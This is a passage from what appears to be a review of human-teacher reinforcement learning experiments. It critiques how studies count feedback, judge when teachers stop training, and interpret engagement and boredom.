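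A more important problem is that Loftin and colleagues report their results with people as the number of actions the dog took, including those that got no response, yet conclude that their algorithms learn from people with less feedback. Because a rat appeared every two seconds, this number is a good measure of the teacher's time, but it does not show how many times the teacher pressed a key.

They did count both for scripted teachers, which were programs that gave feedback according to SABL's own model of human behaviour. The learner had to work out which of 192 possible policies the teacher wanted in a 15 by 15 grid. The score was the effort needed to reach a fixed criterion, which was that the right policy had become the most likely one.

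| Scripted teacher | Algorithm | Steps | Feedback signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | I-SABL | 44 | 39 |
| Mostly rewards correct moves | I-SABL | 69 | 54 |
| Mostly rewards correct moves | SABL | 153 | 71 |
| Mostly punishes mistakes | I-SABL | 76 | 15 |

The teacher who mostly rewards correct moves most resembles the dog trainers in the second study. With this teacher, I-SABL needed 55% fewer steps than SABL but only 24% fewer feedback signals, and the margins of error for the signals overlap. Its advantage with real dog trainers may therefore have been smaller in key presses than in time. The choice of unit also changes which teaching style looks most efficient. With I-SABL, punishing only mistakes took the most steps of the three styles but by far the fewest signals, because the learner gets less feedback as it makes fewer mistakes.

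Loftin and colleagues also ran paid versions of the dog task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants received $0.25, plus a bonus of $0.25 or $0.75 if the policy reached 90% accuracy (at least eleven of twelve directions correct). Some could see the current accuracy on the screen. The researchers used these sessions to study how people reward and punish. They could also have used them to test whether people train for longer when they know how much the dog has left to learn.

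They also analysed only paid sessions in which the dog reached at least 50% accuracy, to exclude people who did the minimum for their money. This filter is sensible in a study of teaching styles, but in a comparison of feedback efficiency it would favour methods whose teachers often quit early. A researcher who needs such a filter should at least report how many sessions it removed for each method.

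### Sophie's Kitchen

Teachers who choose when to stop can still produce good policies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to play Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Players used the mouse to send positive or negative messages of whatever strength they chose, but could not tell Sophie what to do.

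The players taught for as long as they felt necessary. The written instructions suggested that they continue until they believed Sophie could bake the cake by herself or until they had had enough fun with the game. An experimenter then tested whether Sophie could bake the cake without help. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie completed.

Thomaz and colleagues report that only one of the 18 people failed to teach Sophie the task. The figure of 17 successes is slightly uncertain because a software error interrupted four sessions on the first day. On the strictest count, which excludes those sessions, 13 of 14 people finished the complete task, still a much higher success rate than in the dog studies.

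Payment may be part of the reason, since a player who stopped too early risked losing up to $5, whereas the dog trainers' instructions mentioned no penalty for stopping before the dog was fully trained. The tasks were also very different. Sophie's players knew exactly what the test would be, since it used the same kitchen and cake as the training. The game announced each finished cake and then started a new round, so players could see Sophie succeed several times before they stopped. The dog trainers had no equivalent sign of success, because the dog could chase away ten rats in a row and still be wrong about two of the twelve points.

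The test in Sophie's Kitchen therefore measured the quality of the final policy, but only in situations the player had already watched, so it was not a held-out evaluation. Sophie might have passed the test but failed to bake the same cake if the bowl had started on the table.

The experiment also cannot be used to rank teaching methods by efficiency, because every player used the same learning algorithm. Thomaz and colleagues wanted to know how people naturally teach, so they measured the number of messages per action, which rose during most of the session, and what people seemed to mean by their messages. Fifteen of the 18 players sent positive messages about an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. These messages made no sense as reactions to something Sophie had done, so the players were probably trying to tell her what to pick up next. The algorithm treated the messages as rewards for the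 current situation. A count of messages would include them, although they did not teach Sophie what the player intended.

### When researchers want a higher count

In the dog studies, a shorter session counts as a better result. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) came close to the opposite view in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Twenty university students with no background in machine learning trained a car in Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task from the TAMER study. Ten judged whether the car's last action was correct ("evaluative advice"), and ten told it whether to accelerate left or right next ("informative advice"). Everyone heard an explanation of the best strategy before they started.

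In the study by Bignold and colleagues, each session continued until the participant believed that the car had learned the correct behaviour or got tired of giving advice. The instructions for the dog task had not mentioned tiredness, so a bored participant had to claim that training was complete or leave the study, and the data include only the sessions that participants said were complete. The car study made it easier to admit tiredness, but its results don't separate tired participants from those who thought the car had learned.

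People who told the car what to do gave advice on more than twice as many steps as people who judged its actions. They also responded to nearly twice the share of steps on which they could give advice. Bignold and colleagues interpret this as higher engagement and conclude that these participants were willing to help for longer.

The evidence for the difference is weaker than this suggests. With ten people in each group, the difference in the number of steps is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of steps is not (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues call the second difference significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, citing the small sample. They probably chose that threshold after seeing the results, since it is exactly the p-value of another comparison in the same paper.

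A bigger problem is that the result has several possible explanations. Informative teachers may have given more advice because they enjoyed it more, but their cars may also have needed more advice before they looked competent, or the evaluative teachers may have given up. Testing each car after its teacher left would help to separate these explanations. Bignold and colleagues did not report such a test, and say that the car's performance was not their main focus because earlier work had compared the two kinds of advice with simulated teachers. They also gave the car a low learning rate so that it would take longer to learn on its own and the experiment would focus on what people did.

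The paper includes maps of the positions and speeds that the cars reached during training. The cars that received informative advice went faster and visited more of these states. This doesn't necessarily mean they learned a better policy, because the cars carried out every action the teacher suggested. A participant who knew the best strategy could therefore have produced the same map by driving a car up the hill themselves, even if the car had learned nothing.

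Bignold and colleagues also report the share of steps with advice, because the raw count depends on how fast the car learns. A car that learns quickly reaches the top in fewer steps, which leaves fewer chances to give advice. The share corrects for the length of the session but not for the reason it ended, so a participant who gives advice on each of the first ten steps and then walks away scores 100%.

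This measure also conflicts somewhat with the purpose of the research. According to the paper's introduction, the time required of the human advisor "should remain as low as possible", and methods of giving advice should reduce the number of interactions. By that standard, the group that gave twice as much advice did worse, unless its cars learned more.

If teachers gave half as much feedback with one method as with another, a researcher following Loftin and colleagues would call the first method twice as efficient, and one following Bignold and colleagues would call the second twice as engaging. Both could be right, because efficiency is about how fast the learner improves and engagement is about how willing the teacher is to continue, but each claim needs evidence beyond the amount of feedback. To show efficiency, a researcher must also measure the policy, as Loftin and colleagues did.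 To show engagement, a researcher could ask teachers whether they wanted to continue. Bignold and colleagues asked a similar question, whether participants had spent too much or too little time with the car. Most people in both groups were happy with the time they had spent, and there was no significant difference between the groups.

*Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) describes people who kept giving advice without enjoying it. Its two experiments had 24 and 30 participants, all new to machine learning. Each participant trained four programs to find a character in a Minecraft maze, using the arrow keys to suggest a direction. One program followed each suggestion for one step, another followed it for five steps, a third waited two seconds before obeying, and a fourth obeyed only 60% of the time.

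Participants could repeat the maze as often as they thought necessary for satisfactory performance, or stop because of frustration or for any other reason. Of the four programs, the one that often ignored them was the most frustrating and got the worst ratings. Yet in the first experiment, participants did not give it less advice when it came late in the session, although they gave less to the other programs when those came late. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that its unpredictable behaviour kept people engaged. If so, designers should not want more of this kind of engagement.

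They report advice, steps, training time and reward as averages per attempt at the maze, a common practice that can hide the effect of the teacher's decision to stop. Imagine a learner that needs 20 suggestions in each of its first two attempts and five in each attempt after that. A teacher who stops after two attempts gives 40 suggestions, an average of 20 per attempt. A teacher who continues for ten attempts gives 80, an average of eight. The teacher who stops early looks more efficient by the total but much less efficient by the average, though the learner is the same in both cases.

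The reward figures have the same weakness as the maps in the Mountain Car study. The programs earned their rewards during training, while a person steered them through the maze. The program that obeyed for one step at a time earned the most, but this may reflect how easy it was to steer more than what it could do alone. A few attempts without advice after the participant had stopped would have shown how well each program did alone.

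### Counts for backflips

Some of the best-known feedback counts come from demonstrations of new behaviour rather than from user studies. Christiano and colleagues, whose method learns from comparisons between short video clips, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 queries, in less than an hour. They used 800 queries to teach another simulated robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in a racing game to stay level with other cars. Four years later, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) reported in *PEBBLE* that the same kind of robot did a backflip after only 50 queries. They used 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave one of its front legs.

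Neither paper appears to explain why training ended at these numbers, so they aren't enough to conclude that PEBBLE is 18 times as efficient at teaching backflips. The researchers may have chosen the numbers in advance, or they may have stopped when the robot looked right to them. If they stopped when it looked right, the counts have all the problems of teacher-determined stopping, with very few teachers. Christiano and colleagues also gave the feedback for these demonstrations themselves, and people who designed an algorithm presumably know better than most which answers will help it.

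The quality of the backflips is also uncertain. Both groups had a known reward function to score their methods on standard tasks, but not on the backflip. They chose the backflip partly for that reason, to show that people could teach a behaviour nobody had defined in code, and they presented the results on video. Christiano and colleagues add that their robot could consistently flip, land upright and repeat the movement, but they give no success rate.

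A video is good evidence that a robot can do a backflip, which may be enough for these demonstrations, but it is a poor way to compare methods because a robot that lands 95 flips out of 100 and one that lands 60 can both produce an impressive clip. PEBBLE's robot also explores on its own before the first query, so some of the saving in human feedback comes from extra practice that the query count leaves out. To compare the two methods on this task, a researcher could train several robots with each, record how many upright landings each robot makes in 100 attempts after 50, 200 and 900 queries, and include the robots that never learn to flip.

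## Experiments on whether teachers know what the learner has learned

A teacher who decides when to stop training relies on an impression of what the policy has learned. To test the accuracy of that impression, researchers have to record what the teacher believes or decides and measure the policy's performance at the same time. A few experiments have done this, mostly with robots and simple household or sorting tasks.

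### Questions that make a robot look confused

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) made the most direct comparison. A robot arm learned by showing a person two movements, and the person chose one or answered "I don't know". In one task, the robot had to learn where to stack dishes and how high above the table to carry them.

Many systems of this kind choose the question whose answer would be most informative, which can mislead people about what the robot has learned. Suppose the robot has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. A very informative question contrasts a low movement with a high one, and the high one may not stack the dishes at all. Someone watching could easily conclude that the robot still hasn't learned where to stack them.

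Habibian and colleagues compared these "informative" questions with a mixed method that also tries to reveal what the robot has learned. For example, both movements in a mixed-method question might stack the dishes correctly but carry them at different heights. The method assumes that people treat whatever stays the same across the last few questions as learned and whatever varies as uncertain. It balances how much the person would learn from a question against how much the robot would learn from the answer. In simulations with 100 artificial users, purely informative questions revealed no more to the user about the robot's learning than random questions did. When questions were chosen only to reveal its learning, the robot learned about as slowly as it did from random ones. The mixed method did well both at teaching the robot and at showing the user what it had learned.

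Ten people then taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, once with each method. After each question they could stop teaching and deploy the robot, up to a maximum of twelve questions. The researchers also measured regret:

regret = reward of the behaviour the person wants most − reward of the behaviour the robot has learned

Both rewards are calculated from the person's own preferences, so a regret of zero means the robot does exactly what that person wants. The researchers counted the robot as ready when regret first fell below 0.2, which typically happened after two to four questions. With informative questions, people were never confident enough to deploy the robot and answered all twelve questions. With the mixed method, they deployed it after about six questions.

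The robot learned about equally fast with both methods, according to the simulations and an earlier experiment in which ten other people rated its final behaviour. The mixed method looks at least twice as efficient by feedback count alone because teachers could recognise a finished robot with that method, but with the other they couldn't and kept giving feedback. Method A's teacher in the dishwasher example made the opposite error, stopping early because the policy looked better than it was.

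The size of the gap is uncertain. The count of twelve is censored, since nobody knows how long people would have continued without the limit. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.2, and the first time regret falls below it is only the earliest point the robot could be ready. A careful teacher might reasonably ask another question or two to make sure. One participant also changed their preferences several times, so there was no clear moment when that robot was ready.

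In a second task, the same ten people taught the robot which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or back. The researchers had secretly prevented the robot from learning the choice of cup. After twelve questions, people rated how well it had learned each of the three preferences. With informative questions, their ratings were near the middle of the scale for all three, including the two it had learned. With the mixed method, they correctly identified the choice of cup as the preference it had not learned. All three differences were significant (p < 0.001).

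The mixed questions can therefore help a teacher notice when further teaching is hopeless or unnecessary. But this robot's estimates showed that it was uncertain about the cup. A teacher could still think a robot had finished learning if it was confidently wrong about situations that its questions never showed.

### Behaviour on display and behaviour learned

The movements a robot shows a teacher during training can look poor even when it has learned well, because a learning algorithm may show behaviour that it would never choose after training. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, measured the quality of these movements separately from how well the robot had learned. In their system, a person ranks several robot movements from worst to best, and the algorithm chooses the next set.

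The experiments compared three ways to choose which movements a person ranks. Information gain picks movements whose ranking should reveal the most about the person's preferences, so the movements are usually very different from each other. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, concentrates on movements similar to those the person ranked highly. CMA-ES-IG also looks for movements similar to the highly ranked ones, but picks those that are easy to tell apart.

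Each method was tested on 100 simulated users, who each gave 30 rankings of four movements. "Alignment" was the similarity between the learned preferences and the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. "Quality" was the average reward of the movements on display. These are the averages over the 30 rankings in the smallest task, which had eight features:

| Method | Alignment: what it had learned | Quality: what it showed |
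|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| CMA-ES | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.83 | 0.75 |

All three learned the preferences about equally well, with information gain very slightly ahead. Yet the movements it showed were no better on average than random ones and did not improve. A teacher who judged it by those movements would think it had learned nothing. In the largest task, with 32 features, information gain also learned less than the others (0.37, compared with 0.49 and 0.52), so its poor movements there partly reflected weaker learning.

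In a study with 14 people, Dennler and colleagues used a robot arm that handed over objects and a small social robot that made emotional gestures. The movements had four and six features, so the smallest simulation is the closest match. Participants rated how much the robot had adapted to them on a scale from 0 to 8. CMA-ES-IG scored 5.18, CMA-ES 4.69 and information gain 4.48. The difference between CMA-ES-IG and information gain is significant (p = 0.009), but all the differences are much smaller than the gap in displayed quality. One possible reason is that participants could press a button at any time to see the movement the system predicted they would like best, which showed them more directly what it had learned.

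The study can't show how these impressions affect stopping. The paper describes the ranking cycle as continuing until the participant is satisfied, but in the experiment people rated each method after five minutes, and the results include no stopping points. People might stop sooner if the robot shows better movements, as they did with the mixed questions in the dish-stacking task, but only the earlier experiment tested this.

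### Signals from the learner during a demonstration

When a teacher demonstrates a task, the learner may show no behaviour until teaching ends. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried to fix this by having the learner, a robot, predict the teacher's next action. Each time the teacher picks up an object to sort, the robot looks towards the bin where it expects the object to go. If it looks at the wrong bin, the teacher knows the robot needs more examples of that kind.

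The first tests of the idea used modelled teachers, programs that tracked what a learner should have learned from each example. The programs were given the rule by which the learner updated its estimates, but not its starting assumptions or the features it could use. Without signals, they significantly overestimated the learner's performance. In some conditions the learner lacked a necessary feature and could never learn the task, but the programs' estimates of its performance still rose because they had given it good examples. With signals, they estimated the learner's performance accurately in most conditions.

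The researchers then recruited 87 people online to teach a virtual learner two rules. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. People had to give as few examples as possible while still making sure that the learner knew both rules, so they decided when to stop. Afterwards they rated how well it had learned each rule, and the researchers calculated:

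discrepancy = teacher's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1 − measured performance on that rule

A positive number means that the teacher overestimated the learner. Everyone taught once without signals and then once with them, but different groups had different learners:

- An open-minded learner could learn both rules. Signals made its teachers more confident and more accurate but did not change its final performance, which implies that teachers without signals had underestimated it.
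- A learner without information about shape could not learn the outer rule. Signals made people more aware of this, so teachers without signals had overestimated it.
- A learner with a strong initial bias towards the nearest bin could learn both rules, but needed more examples from the outer ring. With signals, people gave it more of these, and its final performance improved.

The human teachers therefore erred in both directions, while the modelled teachers mainly overestimated what the learner knew. People without signals seem to have had only a vague idea of what each learner knew, so they underestimated the good learner and overestimated the bad one. In a comparison of teaching methods, such errors would make a good learner look worse than it is and a bad learner look better.

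Signals did not always shorten teaching. People gave significantly more examples to the learner without shape information when they could see its predictions, because they kept trying to teach the outer rule until they realised it was impossible. The undergraduates who persisted with Macchione and Coldren's unsolvable puzzle were similarly slow to give up. The learner's final performance was also lower with signals than without them. The signals seem harmful by both measures, although the teachers ended with a more accurate view of the robot. Some of the change may also reflect practice, since the session with signals always came second.

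### Confidence about when to stop

Huang and colleagues repeated the task with a real robot and 17 students, using only the learner with the initial bias. The robot signalled its predictions by turning its head, but nobody told the students what this meant. Nine of them worked it out, while the others thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or nodding to show that it had understood.

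The head movements led to better teaching and a more accurate view of the inner rule among the nine teachers who understood them, but neither improved among the other eight. Both groups said that the movements made it easier to know when to stop teaching, including the eight who had misunderstood them (p = 0.036). The number of examples did not change significantly in either group.

The online participants showed the opposite mismatch. Signals gave many of them a more accurate view of the learner, but did not significantly change how easy they found it to know when to stop. How confident people feel about stopping is therefore poor evidence of whether they should stop. The eight students are a very small sample, but the point matters because researchers usually assess teachers' understanding with questionnaires after the session, as Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) found in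 *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*. A typical item asks people whether they could tell what the robot had learned, and someone who misread the robot's gaze could sincerely agree.

### Efficacy, efficiency and the choice of tests

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, compared displays by their effect on the policy itself. They defined two measures:

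efficacy = situations the robot can handle correctly ÷ all situations in the task

efficiency = efficacy ÷ number of demonstrations

Efficacy measures the quality of the final policy, and efficiency is the average gain per demonstration. If five demonstrations teach a robot to handle 112 of 140 situations, efficacy is 0.80 and efficiency is 0.16. Teachers who leave some situations uncovered have usually overestimated how far the robot could generalise. Teachers can also give redundant demonstrations because they underestimate how much the robot has learned from earlier ones.

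In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a flat maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, and the researchers tested it from 140 points in that zone. People gave as many demonstrations as they thought necessary. In one phase, they received no feedback. In another, after each demonstration, they saw a map showing a path from every test point, green if it succeeded and red if it failed. In the remaining phase, they had the map and a set of rules about where to demonstrate next.

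Without the map, people tended to give too few demonstrations. Only seven of the 30 achieved reasonably good efficacy, compared with close to the maximum for everyone who had the map. Median efficiency rose from 7.6% without feedback to 13.4% with the map and 14% with the map and rules. The rules made no significant difference. (Sena and Howard call the increase from 7.6% to 13.4% an improvement of about 180%, but it is an increase of 76%.)

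The map therefore helped people to continue for long enough. The efficiency scores do not show whether it also helped them to stop in time, because the researchers counted only the demonstrations needed to reach 90% of the test points. Someone who reached 90% after six demonstrations and then gave ten more would still be scored on six. For teachers who never reached 90%, the score used all of their demonstrations, so only these scores depended on when the teacher decided to stop.

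The second experiment was more realistic. At a plant nursery, 36 workers taught a robot arm to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions and drop them in a bin. Each worker had three sessions of up to 15 minutes and could stop earlier. The researchers assigned nine people to each of four conditions:

- No feedback: the teacher saw the robot perform only after the session.
- Replay: after each demonstration, the robot tried the same plant.
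- Batch feedback: after each demonstration, the robot tried plants at the four corners and centre of the tray.
- Selected feedback: the teacher chose when to test the robot and on which plant.

| Condition | Mean efficiency | Tray positions left uncovered | Redundant demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 12.8% | 499 | 54 |
| Replay | 13.9% | 619 | 51 |
| Batch feedback | 23.5% | 827 | 6 |
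| Selected feedback | 15.3% | 485 | 39 |

Batch feedback was significantly more efficient than each of the other conditions, but it left the most positions uncovered. Each condition had nine people, with three sessions per person and 100 positions per session, for a total of 2,700 positions. Batch feedback left about 31% of these uncovered, compared with 18% for no feedback.

These results are compatible because stopping early raises the average gain per demonstration, as it did for Method A. Dividing the approximate efficacy by the efficiency suggests that teachers gave about three demonstrations per session with batch feedback and about six with no feedback. Teachers with batch feedback probably also chose better demonstrations, since few were redundant, but early demonstrations are less likely to be redundant anyway. A fairer test would compare the policies after the same number of demonstrations,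 such as three. Sena and Howard had the data for this because they rebuilt the model after each demonstration to identify the redundant ones.

They offer two explanations for the uncovered positions: the teachers may have stopped too soon because they thought the robot had seen enough, or they may have run out of time. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so five attempts took just over two minutes, and nobody could fit more than seven rounds into a session. A typical session had only about three rounds, so some teachers probably stopped by choice, but the results do not show which ones. Five successful tests may also have reassured teachers too much, because a robot can succeed at the corners and centre of a tray and still fail between them.

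Teachers who chose their own tests were not significantly more efficient than teachers who got no feedback, and they left almost as many positions uncovered. Sena and Howard conclude that beginners cannot be expected to know how to test for generalisation without training. Replay was no better, since success on a plant the teacher has just demonstrated is weak evidence of success on the other 99. Replay did help people notice their own mistakes, and it was the only condition in which nobody demonstrated the wrong plant.

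### Praise for the right lesson

Teachers can also learn from feedback whether the robot learned what they meant to teach. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot ideas such as "blue" or "all different shapes", which it needed for a puzzle like Sudoku. Participants showed it three tokens at a time and wrote down what they intended to teach. If all three tokens were blue, the robot learned "blue", whatever the teacher had written.

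One group received feedback based on a mismatch score:

mismatch = 1 − intended concepts learned ÷ all concepts learned in that round

A score of 0 means that the robot learned only what was intended, and a score of 1 means that it learned nothing or nothing that was intended. The first group received this score, the second heard only whether the robot had learned something, and the third received no score. All three groups saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth round. Average scores were 81% of the maximum in the first group, 73% in the second and 68% in the third. The difference between the first two groups was barely significant on a one-sided test.

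Richter and colleagues also looked at what teachers did after positive feedback. In the next round, teachers in the mismatch group taught another concept in 54% of cases, compared with 47% in the second group. By the fifth round, these figures had fallen to 29% and 27%. Richter and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that feedback based on intentions keeps teachers engaged.

This is weak evidence about willingness to continue. Sessions ended when the robot had learned every concept or after 25 rounds, so teachers did not choose when to stop. The figures measure successful teaching, which depends on skill as well as effort. Teachers in the mismatch group also received positive feedback only when they had taught what they intended, so those who received it probably already understood the robot better. Teachers in the second group could receive it for teaching something by accident.

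The questionnaire is more useful for judging what teachers knew. People who received no score had taught their robots about nine of the 13 concepts on average. When asked whether they had taught the robot several concepts, however, they averaged 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. The mismatch group averaged 3.32 and the second group 3.56, although the second group had taught fewer concepts than the first. A simple report that the robot had learned something may therefore raise teachers' opinion of their own success more than a report that leads to better teaching does.

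### Reasons to step in or hold back

None of these experiments asked people what they looked for when they judged a learner. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One was a cleaning robot and the other was an arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. The viewers could not intervene, but they gave 204 answers describing how they would help.

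The researchers grouped viewers' reasons for stepping in by whether the behaviour was a pattern or a single event, whether the viewer compared it with the robot's earlier behaviour or with what the task required, and whether the viewer wanted it. This separates consistent improvement over the past ("really improved its pathway") from consistent success at the task, which the researchers call "Mastering". Both may please a teacher, but only success at the task is a good reason to stop training. A teacher who judges mainly by improvement may overrate a robot that started badly.

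Viewers who would have done nothing also had different reasons. Some thought that the robot had mastered the task, which Hilpert and colleagues call "Satisfied Supervision". Others wanted it to explore by itself, wanted to check whether it could manage without help, or had run out of ideas ("I have reached the end of my wisdom"). Running out of ideas is close to the hopelessness condition in the model of the teacher's decision, and satisfied supervision is close to acceptance. A record of key presses, like TAMER's, would not distinguish these reasons.

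*Teaching is a Process* did not measure stopping points or compare viewers' claims of mastery with the robots' test results. A companion study, *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), did compare viewers' judgements with performance. Viewers thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the arm was learning faster later, which matched the robots' learning curves. People can therefore see which of two robots is improving faster, at least in videos that sample the whole of training. Judging whether either robot is good enough to use is harder, and requires a standard as well as a sense of progress.

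### Which displays improve the stopping point

The strongest evidence is for the mixed questions in the dish-stacking task, because that experiment recorded both when people stopped teaching and when the robot was ready. But the robot had only two preferences to learn, and ten people taught it.

The coloured map also worked well. It showed people the researchers' own test results, which stopped them from finishing too early. A teacher who continues until the map is green is applying a fixed criterion, even though they are free to stop at any time. The map is a good solution when a computer can calculate every path in a small maze. It would be impractical for the plant tray if the robot had to perform each test, because 100 attempts at 25 seconds each would take almost 42 minutes after every demonstration.

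For the plant tray, five well-spread tests improved the average value of a demonstration but did not bring teachers closer to a complete policy. Predictions shown through gaze or movement helped people understand a simple sorting robot, but there is no evidence that they helped people stop teaching closer to when the robot was ready. These tasks all had a short list of rules or positions that the researchers could check, so the results may not carry over to a robot that has to work in many different homes, where no small set of tests covers everything.

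Displays also take up the teacher's time. With batch feedback, three demonstrations required more than six minutes of watching the robot, which the count of demonstrations does not include. A comparison of displays should include that time and any effect the display has on how long people are willing to teach.

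## Studies of effort, boredom and motivation during teaching

A display can change how much effort teachers are willing to make, as well as what they know about the learner. Researchers usually study this effort by recording how often a teacher gives feedback over a session. The rate can fall, or drop to zero, for four main reasons:

- The learner needs less feedback because it makes fewer mistakes.
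- The teacher is satisfied with the policy, whether or not it is good.
- The teacher is tired or bored.
- The teacher has lost hope that more feedback will help.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need other data, and would expect roughly these patterns:

| Reason for less feedback | Measured quality of the policy | When the learner makes an obvious new mistake | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|
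| Learner needs less | High | Teacher responds | Little change |
| Teacher is satisfied | Any level | Teacher responds | Little change |
| Teacher is tired or bored | Any level | Teacher may miss or ignore it | More feedback |
| Teacher has lost hope | Low, or no longer rising | Teacher ignores it | Little change |

Tiredness and satisfaction will overlap in real cases, since a tired teacher may also be easier to satisfy. To help tell them apart, researchers can ask teachers why they stopped and include questions with known answers. *Beyond Labels* (2026) describes a study of how quickly people select and rank words, which included five questions with obvious answers, spread across the beginning, middle and end, to check attention. If teachers start to get such questions wrong late in a session, tiredness or boredom is a more likely explanation than satisfaction.

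Teachers also stay silent for other reasons. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 people to judge moves in recorded games of Pac-Man, and the participants stayed silent 30% of the time on average. A recording can't learn, so this silence was not a response to a learner's progress. A teacher may also be busy. In Mathewson and Pilarski's *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), 13 people trained a simulated robot arm by pressing keys, and gave less feedback when they also had to control it with their own muscles. Others may hold back on purpose, as some of Hilpert and colleagues' viewers said they would.

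### Two displays for a Tetris player

*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a display can keep people training for longer. Over the internet, 51 volunteers trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris, as often as they liked for seven days. A control group of 16 saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar graph of the agent's performance, measured by the number of lines it had cleared in each game. The remaining 19 saw the game and a graph of the agent's uncertainty.

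The program calculated the uncertainty by comparing the current board with the three most similar boards on which it had received feedback. The less these resembled the current board, the taller the bar. A teacher could therefore lower the bar by pressing either key, even the wrong one.

| Compared with the control group | Uncertainty display | Performance display |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1.3 times (p = 0.05) | 2.2 times (p < 0.02) |
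| Pieces the agent placed | 2.7 times (p = 0.076) | 5.7 times (p < 0.01) |
| Feedback given | 3.9 times (p < 0.02) | 1.7 times (p = 0.03) |
| Lines per game, final policy | 30% fewer (p = 0.24) | 34% more (p = 0.27) |

Li and colleagues conclude that only the performance display improved the agent. Agents trained with that display averaged 1,242 lines per game, compared with 927 for the control group and 645 with the uncertainty display, but neither difference is statistically significant. The evidence that the displays increased effort is much stronger, yet nearly four times as much feedback produced no detectable improvement in the policy.

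The same averages show why the rate of feedback is a poor measure of motivation. People with the performance display gave 1.7 times as much feedback over 5.7 times as many pieces, so their rate per piece was about 30% of the control group's. They trained the longest, but someone who saw only their feedback rate might have concluded that they were losing interest.

Almost all the improvement in the agents' play came within the first 600 pieces. Everyone in the control group had stopped by 2,800 pieces, but the longest training run in the study lasted about 20,000. In a run that long, most of the total feedback can come after the policy has stopped improving.

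The uncertainty display drew a lot of feedback that had little effect. The researchers suspected that the display distracted people, who pressed keys to shrink the bar even when they had no opinion about the move. To test this, they took the control group's records, added random rewards and punishments to some of the moves that had received no feedback, and retrained the agents. With random feedback on 25% of those moves, the agents' average uncertainty and final scores came close to those of the uncertainty group. Later in training, 50% matched the uncertainty better, which suggests that people became more distracted after the agent stopped improving. The simulation shows that distraction could have produced these results, but other kinds of poor feedback might produce them too.

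The experiment also can't show whether the control group stopped out of boredom. Li and colleagues define engagement by how long people train and how much and how often they give feedback, so anyone who trains longer is more engaged by definition. The performance graph may have made training more fun, but it also gave people information. A teacher who can see that the agent is still improving has a good reason to continue, while one without a graph may stop because they can't tell whether it is improving.

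### Competition in a science museum

A larger study came closer to isolating motivation, because all its participants could see how their own agent was doing. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) asked 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 352 of them children, to train an agent to play Infinite Mario, a game based on Super Mario. In the competitive conditions, the screen also showed the scores and ranks of the other people in the visitor's group, usually relatives or friends training their own agents in the same room.

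Competition increased feedback only slightly (r = 0.10, p = 0.05), accounting for about 1% of the variation between people. Among visitors told to train the agent with their facial expressions as well as the keys, the effect was smaller and not significant (r = 0.06, p = 0.15). The gains in the agents' final scores were also tiny and not significant in these comparisons (r = 0.04 and 0.05).

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, reanalysed the data from the same 561 visitors with all the conditions in one statistical model. They found that competition significantly improved the agents' performance (p = 0.035), but they don't give an effect size. Because the data are the same, this result doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, and the small correlations in the earlier paper are a better guide to how much competition matters.

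The 2016 paper also shows that feedback in all four conditions rose early in training and then fell steeply. Competition increased feedback before step 1,000, while people were still giving plenty of it. If competition worked mainly by preventing boredom, its effect would probably appear later, when boredom sets in.

A falling average can also be misleading, because it may combine people who slow down with people who leave. Suppose ten visitors each give feedback on 50 of every 200 steps, and five of them leave after step 1,000. If the researchers count the missing visitors as zeros, the average falls to 25, although nobody who stayed has slowed down. If the researchers exclude the missing visitors, the average stays at 50. A graph of individual sessions would show whether people slowed down or left.

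Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the decline as a practical problem. They trained a program on the museum data to estimate from a person's face whether that person would give positive or negative feedback, so that an agent could keep learning when the key presses stop. In a simulation, an agent could learn from these estimates alone. The program does not estimate why the person has stopped pressing keys.

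### Feedback when the learner misbehaves

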